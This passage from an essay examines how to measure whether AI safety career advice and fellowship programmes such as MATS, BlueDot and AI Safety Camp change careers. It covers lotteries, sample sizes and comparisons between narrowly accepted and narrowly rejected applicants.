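The animal advocacy trials are more similar to AI safety advice in format, but they involved different people. Harris had the impression, backed by some internal analysis, that calls help most when someone is keen to help animals and already taking steps, but doesn't yet know much about effective altruism. 80,000 Hours prefers applicants who already know some of effective altruism's ideas. If the same pattern holds in AI safety, 80,000 Hours may be choosing people whose careers its calls change less than average. But its advisers can introduce people to employers in a field that is hard for outsiders to understand, which could make a call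 more valuable.

The careers also differ in how long they take to start. Someone with ten years of marketing experience can start at an animal charity within months, but a physics student may need several years of training to become an AI safety researcher. A six-month survey would miss most of that student's career. The trials also date from 2020 and 2021, before most of today's AI safety jobs existed and before people without a human adviser could get tailored advice from a chatbot. A trial now would measure what a human adviser adds to a chatbot's advice, and the difference between the groups might be smaller.

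### How large a trial would have to be

Harris thought an ideal evaluation would need very long follow-up and very large payments to keep people answering surveys, and would be very challenging and expensive. The commenter suggested cheaper improvements, such as admitting only people with LinkedIn accounts and having somebody rate their later jobs without knowing who had been advised. Both would have liked further follow-up of the trial participants.

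Sample size is just as important. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in how many people enter a field, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly this many people:

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the share who enter without advice and *p₂* the share who enter with it. Suppose 10% of suitable applicants would enter AI safety within two years without a call and 15% would with one. An evaluator would need about 680 people in each group to reliably detect that difference. With 67 people in each group, roughly the size of the animal advocacy trial of calls, the calls would have to raise the share from 10% to about 28% to be reliably detected, and few one-hour conversations are likely to have such a large effect.

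A trial run by a small adviser is therefore unlikely to give a conclusive answer about jobs. 80,000 Hours could probably run a large enough trial. At its early 2026 target of about 300 calls a quarter, it would need about seven months to hold 680 calls. The hard part would be waiting for careers to develop and finding out what happened to nearly everybody.

### Objections to a lottery

80,000 Hours already turns most applicants away because it has too few advisers. If it holds the same number of calls either way, choosing applicants by lottery changes who gets advice but not how many people do. Some people will still object that it is wrong to refuse useful advice for the sake of an experiment, particularly if the advice might help prevent a catastrophe. This objection is stronger for services that could easily take everyone. Animal Advocacy Careers could have taken more people on its course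 at almost no extra cost, and Harris noted that the experiments were partly why the services hadn't reached more participants.

A lottery can also waste calls if staff are good at spotting who would benefit. Nobody knows how good they are, because an applicant who looks promising might also succeed without help. 80,000 Hours could limit the waste by always advising its strongest applicants, always rejecting the weakest, and drawing lots among those in the middle. It would then learn only how advice affects the middle group, which near-miss comparisons also study without a lottery.

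Applicants deserve to know that chance may decide whether they get a call. An organisation can say so on the application form and let people opt out of the research. It should also take care over how it rejects people, both for their sake and to avoid biasing the results. If rejection discourages people, they may give up on the field. The control group would then do worse than if it had never applied, making the call look more useful than it is.

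Offering the control group a call six months later would soften the disappointment, but would leave no comparison group after that. The trial could instead refuse nobody and send extra invitations to a random half of the newsletter's subscribers, but most people ignore invitations. If an invitation leads only one extra person in 20 to have a call, the difference between the groups will be a twentieth as large, and the trial will need roughly 400 times as many people.

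People in the control group may also find help elsewhere. If many of them get a call from another adviser, the trial will still measure what 80,000 Hours adds to the help already available, which is what its funders need to know. But a small difference between the groups wouldn't mean career advice in general is useless, and closing all the advising services at once could do far more damage than the trial suggests.

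The hardest problem is that a few careers may matter far more than the rest. With 680 people in each group, an evaluator could estimate how many more people entered AI safety because of the calls, but not how much good those extra people did. If the lottery put someone like the only person 80,000 Hours rated at 1,000 in the control group, the advice could appear to do harm.

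## Comparing participants with rejected applicants

A lottery shows most clearly what similar people would have done without help, but any organisation that turns applicants away already has a rougher control group. It can compare the applicants it narrowly rejected with those it narrowly accepted. If both groups are equally likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably did little for the people it narrowly accepted.

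In 2026, an evaluation specialist looked for comparisons like this at 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows programme. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. An AI system first searched the programmes' public pages, and the specialist then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
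|---|---|
| A control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

A fellow in one of these training programmes may spend months doing supervised research, while someone 80,000 Hours advises usually has one call. Both kinds of organisation face the same measurement problem, because they choose people who already want to enter the field, count how many do, and ask them what would have happened otherwise. The effect of training should be easier to measure, since a few months of research ought to change a career more than an hour's conversation does.

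The audit covers only what programmes have made public. The 17 also overlap, because the list has separate entries for Kairos and its programmes SPAR and Pathfinder. The zero in the first row is still striking, because most of these programmes score their applicants, reject a large majority of them and keep their contact details.

The programmes' headline figures are very hard to interpret without a comparison group. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave a figure of 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni, in an appeal for donations. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. A programme that admits only people who are nearly ready for a job will have a high placement rate even if it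 teaches them nothing, so LASR's 90% doesn't show that LASR is better than BlueDot at changing careers.

### MATS

MATS is a good case because it publishes more than most. In early to mid-2024, it surveyed participants from its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%.

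A response rate of 46% implies that there were about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't answer. The true share of alumni working in the field would be 36% if none of those 85 did and 90% if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, and MATS said it was separately looking up the alumni who didn't answer, since most people's employers are public.

The survey also asked about publications, and 78% said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS (presumably 78% of those who had published something, since only 68% had). MATS combined the two answers, which makes the result very hard to use. Suppose "probably" means a 70% chance and "possibly" a 20% chance. We would then credit MATS with about 55% of the publications if everyone in the 78% chose "probably", but only 16% if everyone chose "possibly". Even with a precise answer, we wouldn't know how many of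 these participants would have entered AI safety anyway, because the question was about publications, most commonly posts on the forum LessWrong.

The auditor was most struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, although MATS was paying $4,800 a month by summer 2023. People who will do research unpaid are probably among the most likely to enter the field by some other route, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and presenting that as its effect on them. This suspicion is reasonable, but some alumni may have been willing to take part unpaid because they expected the fellowship to help them so much.

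MATS's director replied that the main aim is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that MATS doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants and gives them a mentor, computing power and staff support. Anyone with a better option, such as a job at a leading safety organisation, would presumably take it.

Helping people enter the field sooner is a good aim, but it changes what MATS has to show. If most fellows would have entered the field anyway, the share who now work in it is weak evidence of the programme's effect, and a funder needs to know how many months the programme saved them. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of the scholars who stayed on for an extension were working full time on AI safety within five months. To turn that into months saved, we would need the same figure for similar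 people who didn't get in. The auditor pointed out that this comparison should be easy, because the date of someone's first job in the field is usually public.

A later survey, which 123 alumni answered in late 2025, has the same gap. In every cohort with a breakdown, at least 83% of respondents reported working for an AI safety organisation. MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to fill in the form. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add something to the field. A stronger CV can save an employer time, but it may otherwise only help one good candidate beat another.

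### AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and ML4Good

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. It was the only programme in the audit that had paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research carried out the assessment. Yagudin and Arb's other director had attended the camp, and the camp's organisers commented on the draft, but Holton investigated independently.

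A survey of everyone who had ever taken part got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of those who replied, but 1.6% of all participants if nobody else would have said the same.

To get around this problem, the assessors also looked up 101 people from three past camps, whether or not they had answered. Of these, 21 had first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. The assessors then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction. They concluded that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000.

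This is better evidence than the survey, because people who ignore a questionnaire still have a publication record. But we still don't know how many of the eight would have changed direction without the camp, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that it attracts people who are already interested. Suppose they had also looked up 101 similar people the camp rejected and found that six of them had made the same change. The camp would then have added about two researchers instead of eight, and each would have cost four times as much.

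MATS's director suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had been largely unsuccessful, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. If so, a major funder could get many more assessments by asking for them.

BlueDot's best evidence comes from an alignment course its founders ran in 2022, before most of its present courses existed. They made 342 offers, at a cost of £440 per student. They judged from application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024, they checked an alumni survey and public profiles and found 123 who were working on it roughly full time.

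Of the 105 extra people, 85 had written on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believed most of them would not have been in the field without the course. The whole course cost about £150,000, which is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 or £7,500 for each of the 20.

Separating these two groups was a sensible way to use the application forms. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by 2024 far more people had heard of AI risk and there were more jobs in the field, so some of the 20 might have changed their minds without taking a course. One of the people who ran the course wrote in 2024 that because participants are already interested, "you'll never know the counterfactual". But BlueDot could have looked up the roughly 108 of its 450 applicants who got no offer and seen how many of them had moved towards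 AI safety too. They may have been noticeably weaker candidates, since the course took three-quarters of applicants, but even a crude comparison would have shown how far the whole group was drifting that way.

ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not in the audit, read the auditor's findings and in 2026 published its own impact assessment, which it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good gave its survey's response rate, tried to allow for people who hadn't answered, and included a full cost per outcome. It had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

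### How a near-miss comparison works

The auditor proposed that programmes start with the people they have already accepted and rejected. An evaluator would first choose an outcome, such as working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. The programme would supply the application scores of applicants just above and below its cutoff. The evaluator would look up what both groups are doing now, mostly from LinkedIn, personal websites and conference papers. Because nobody has to answer a survey, this method avoids the uneven dropout that caused so much trouble in the animal advocacy trials.

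Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 70. After 18 months, 65% of all accepted applicants work in AI safety, compared with 10% of all rejected applicants. This comparison is nearly useless because the accepted applicants were much stronger to begin with. Among applicants who scored 70 to 72, 50% work in AI safety, compared with 35% of those who scored 67 to 69. These two groups had much more similar applications, so comparing them removes most of the advantage that came from selection.

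Some of the difference in quality between the two groups remains, because a score of 71 is still a little better than 68. A regression discontinuity design deals with this by fitting a line on each side of the cutoff to estimate how the outcome rises with the score, then measuring the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. Suppose that on both sides, each extra point on the application goes with a two-percentage-point rise in the share who enter the field. The two groups' average scores are three points apart, which accounts for six of the 15 percentage points between the shares who enter the field. The remaining nine are the estimated effect of getting in.

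Economists and sociologists often use this design. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) applied it to research grants for recent PhD graduates in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, applicants who had scored just above the funding line received more than twice as much further research money as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that achievements made possible by the first grant explained the gap. Part of it arose because applicants who had narrowly lost applied for fewer grants afterwards.

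That last finding matters for AI safety too, because applicants discouraged by rejection would make a programme look more useful than it is, as they could in a lottery. Displacement is still a problem, since a fellow may get a job that the person just below the cutoff would otherwise have got. The measured effect also includes the benefit of having a well-known fellowship on one's CV.

Applicants gave their details for admissions decisions, and studying their later careers is a different purpose. The auditor recommended getting new consent from past applicants or documenting a legal justification for using the data without it. Either way, the analysis should replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. For future rounds, a tick box on the application form would be enough to get consent.

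A programme could also run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Someone in the discussion of the audit suggested publicly registering the outcome measure and method first, as Animal Advocacy Careers did for its trials, and having a person who doesn't know which applicants were admitted decide which jobs count.

### Finding the cutoff

The method needs a cutoff that decides who gets in, which can be hard to find. MATS (2026) analysed its selection for the summer 2026 cohort, the first to use a central review of applications. About 2,200 people applied. An AI system graded their applications against a rubric, and the top 600 or so reached the last stage, where each research group ranked its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waiting list.

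The line at 600 is based on a single numerical score, which is useful for comparing applicants on either side of it. For most applicants, the score gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical ability and 15% to soft skills. But very few people just above the line got into MATS, so the comparison would be between two groups who mostly didn't do the fellowship. In MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way ended up on any research group's list.

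The 63 people on the waiting list are the more useful near-misses. An evaluator could compare them with the lowest-ranked people who got offers from the same research groups. Some people on the list may have received late offers, so the evaluator would need to know who did.

Narrowly rejected applicants can also reapply and get in later, or join another programme. About 26% of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes someone who got into MATS after being rejected from the Astra and OpenAI fellowships. In a study of Astra, that person could have been a rejected applicant who entered the field anyway. The evaluator should keep such people in the group set by the programme's first decision on them. The comparison then measures the effect of being accepted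 now rather than having to reapply or look elsewhere, which is close to what a programme needs to know if it mainly wants to speed people up.

### How many people it takes

Most cohorts are too small to study alone. Suppose 35% of near-misses work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 50% of those who just got in. By the formula used for randomised trials, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 170 people in each group:

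*n = 7.84 × [0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50] ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166*

This treats people near the cutoff as if they were interchangeable. A regression discontinuity design needs more people, because scores and admission are so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate. If scores are spread evenly, the cutoff is in the middle and the same slope fits both sides, it needs four times as many, or about 670 in each group.

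| People in each group | Smallest effect it could reliably detect, starting from 35% |
|---|---|
| 15, about one LASR cohort | 35% to 80% |
| 60, about one MATS waiting list | 35% to 60% |
| 170, about three MATS waiting lists | 35% to 50% |

The table uses the simple comparison and is only approximate for very small groups. A programme the size of LASR would need about 11 cohorts to reach 170 people, and by then the fellowship might be very different. ARENA, with about 30 participants at a time, would need six cohorts.

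The auditor therefore suggested combining several programmes in one study. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety fellowships in 2026, so there are enough people. But a combined result wouldn't show which programmes work. The programmes would also have to agree on what counts as AI safety work, and they currently all use different definitions.

A study with 60 people in each group could easily miss an effect of 15 percentage points, but a funder who sees no significant difference may conclude that the programme failed. It is better to report the range of effects that the data allow. A range from −2 to 32 points would leave open whether the programme had any effect, but it would still be evidence against the assumption that the programme was responsible for nearly every alumnus's career.

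### Near-misses for a call

80,000 Hours has far more applicants than any single fellowship cohort. It received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls in 2024, but these figures don't give an exact acceptance rate, because some accepted applicants may never book a call and calls in January can follow applications from the previous year. 80,000 Hours has also begun offering calls to talented people it approaches itself. A study would need the decision for each applicant.

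A call probably changes fewer careers than a fellowship does, so a study of calls would have to be larger. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 people in each group, as in a randomised trial. 80,000 Hours held 4,247 calls from 2022 to 2024, so an evaluator could compare roughly the weakest sixth of the people it accepted with a similar number it just rejected. The full discontinuity design would require about 2,700 people on each side of the cutoff, which is most of the people who had calls, including many who were far from the cutoff.

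The software that first assesses recent applicants gives an evaluator consistent assessments to work with. But borderline applicants, who matter for this study, are more likely to get a human reviewer, who may notice something the software leaves out. If reviewers tend to let in the applicants who seem most determined, participants will do better than rejected applicants even if the call is useless. The evaluator would need to know what the reviewers decided and why.

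When 80,000 Hours raised its bar, it began to reject people it would previously have advised. As a second comparison, an evaluator could take applicants who fall between the two bars and compare those who applied before the change with those who applied after it. The job market will have changed in the meantime, so the evaluator should subtract any change in outcomes among applicants who would have been rejected under both bars. If the two comparisons gave similar results, the finding would be much more convincing.

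All of this would take time to set up, but it would answer a question we can't answer with the present data. People who had a call in 2024 rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7, and the average has stayed close to 6 since 2020. Rejected applicants can't rate a call they didn't have, but we can compare their careers with those of participants.

### The strongest participants

A near-miss comparison shows what a programme does for people who barely got in, and they may not be the people who matter most. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that it runs a bootcamp of 15 people mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. It admits the rest partly because it can't tell in advance who the three will be. Someone from the bottom tenth of those admitted almost never ends up in the top tenth.

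The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without help, so a programme may change more careers among borderline applicants. That is plausible if the outcome is having a job in the field, but much less convincing for the rare, very large successes. One MATS alumnus reported that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. Without the programme, Apollo's founder might well have found a research job elsewhere but never started the organisation. A comparison of job titles among borderline applicants would miss that effect.

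The design is therefore best suited to deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, or whether an adviser should take another hundred calls. To decide whether MATS should exist at all, a funder would also have to investigate its biggest successes one by one, and would face the same difficulties 80,000 Hours did when it tried this.

### Real bars and noisy scores

The auditor called the cutoffs "relatively arbitrary", but that isn't true everywhere. The person who had worked with ML4Good explained that a bootcamp with room for 25 people may accept only 15 because only 15 meet its standard. The comparison only requires that people just above and just below the cutoff be similar, even if the cutoff isn't arbitrary, and the same person expected the 15th and 16th candidates to differ very little. A real standard undermines the comparison only if there is a wide gap in quality between the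 last person accepted and the first one rejected.

Noise in the scores mostly helps this comparison, because it makes admission depend more on luck. The scores seem to contain a lot of noise. MATS found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These figures cover only the people MATS accepted, so they don't measure how well it separates strong applicants from hopeless ones, but they suggest that its ranking of similar applicants is unreliable.

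It would do more harm if reviewers applied different standards. Someone who had managed technical hiring described a panel whose members had different ideas of a strong candidate, a difference that wasn't visible in the final scores. If one reviewer would give a 70 to an application that another would give a 60, applicants just above and below the cutoff may not be alike. Programmes can check for this without career data by measuring how far apart two reviewers' scores for the same application tend to be.

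### Waiting for results

MATS's director also objected that results come too late. He expects AGI within a few years, and MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. He was replying mainly to a suggestion that MATS admit some of its best applicants by lottery. With a lottery, MATS would lose good fellows and annoy its mentors, who choose their own fellows and work without pay.

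These are serious reasons not to run a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. People who applied in 2024 have had more than 18 months to find a job. As the auditor pointed out, an evaluator could look them up now without changing any admission decisions. This would take a few weeks of somebody's time, and AI tools could do much of the searching.

### Evaluations that funders keep private

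Unpublished comparisons may exist. MATS's director said that Coefficient Giving has done several very detailed investigations of MATS's impact but published none of them. He thought Coefficient Giving's staff might do this better than an independent evaluator, because few evaluators have the expertise to judge AI safety research. He also said he would support an independent evaluator for the field, though MATS couldn't fund one without a conflict of interest.

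Critics in the discussion replied that understanding AI safety and measuring a programme's effect are different skills. A funder mainly has to choose the best available grant, and can do so without carefully estimating what participants would have done otherwise. Expertise matters much more for judging the quality of a fellow's research than for finding out whether a rejected applicant has a job in the field.

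Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can check the private investigations, though they may be excellent. Other donors can't use them, and neither can someone deciding whether to spend three months on a fellowship. If the investigations rely on alumni surveys and interviews, they have the same gap as the published reports, however detailed they are. Coefficient Giving could settle this by saying whether its staff have ever followed up with applicants MATS rejected.
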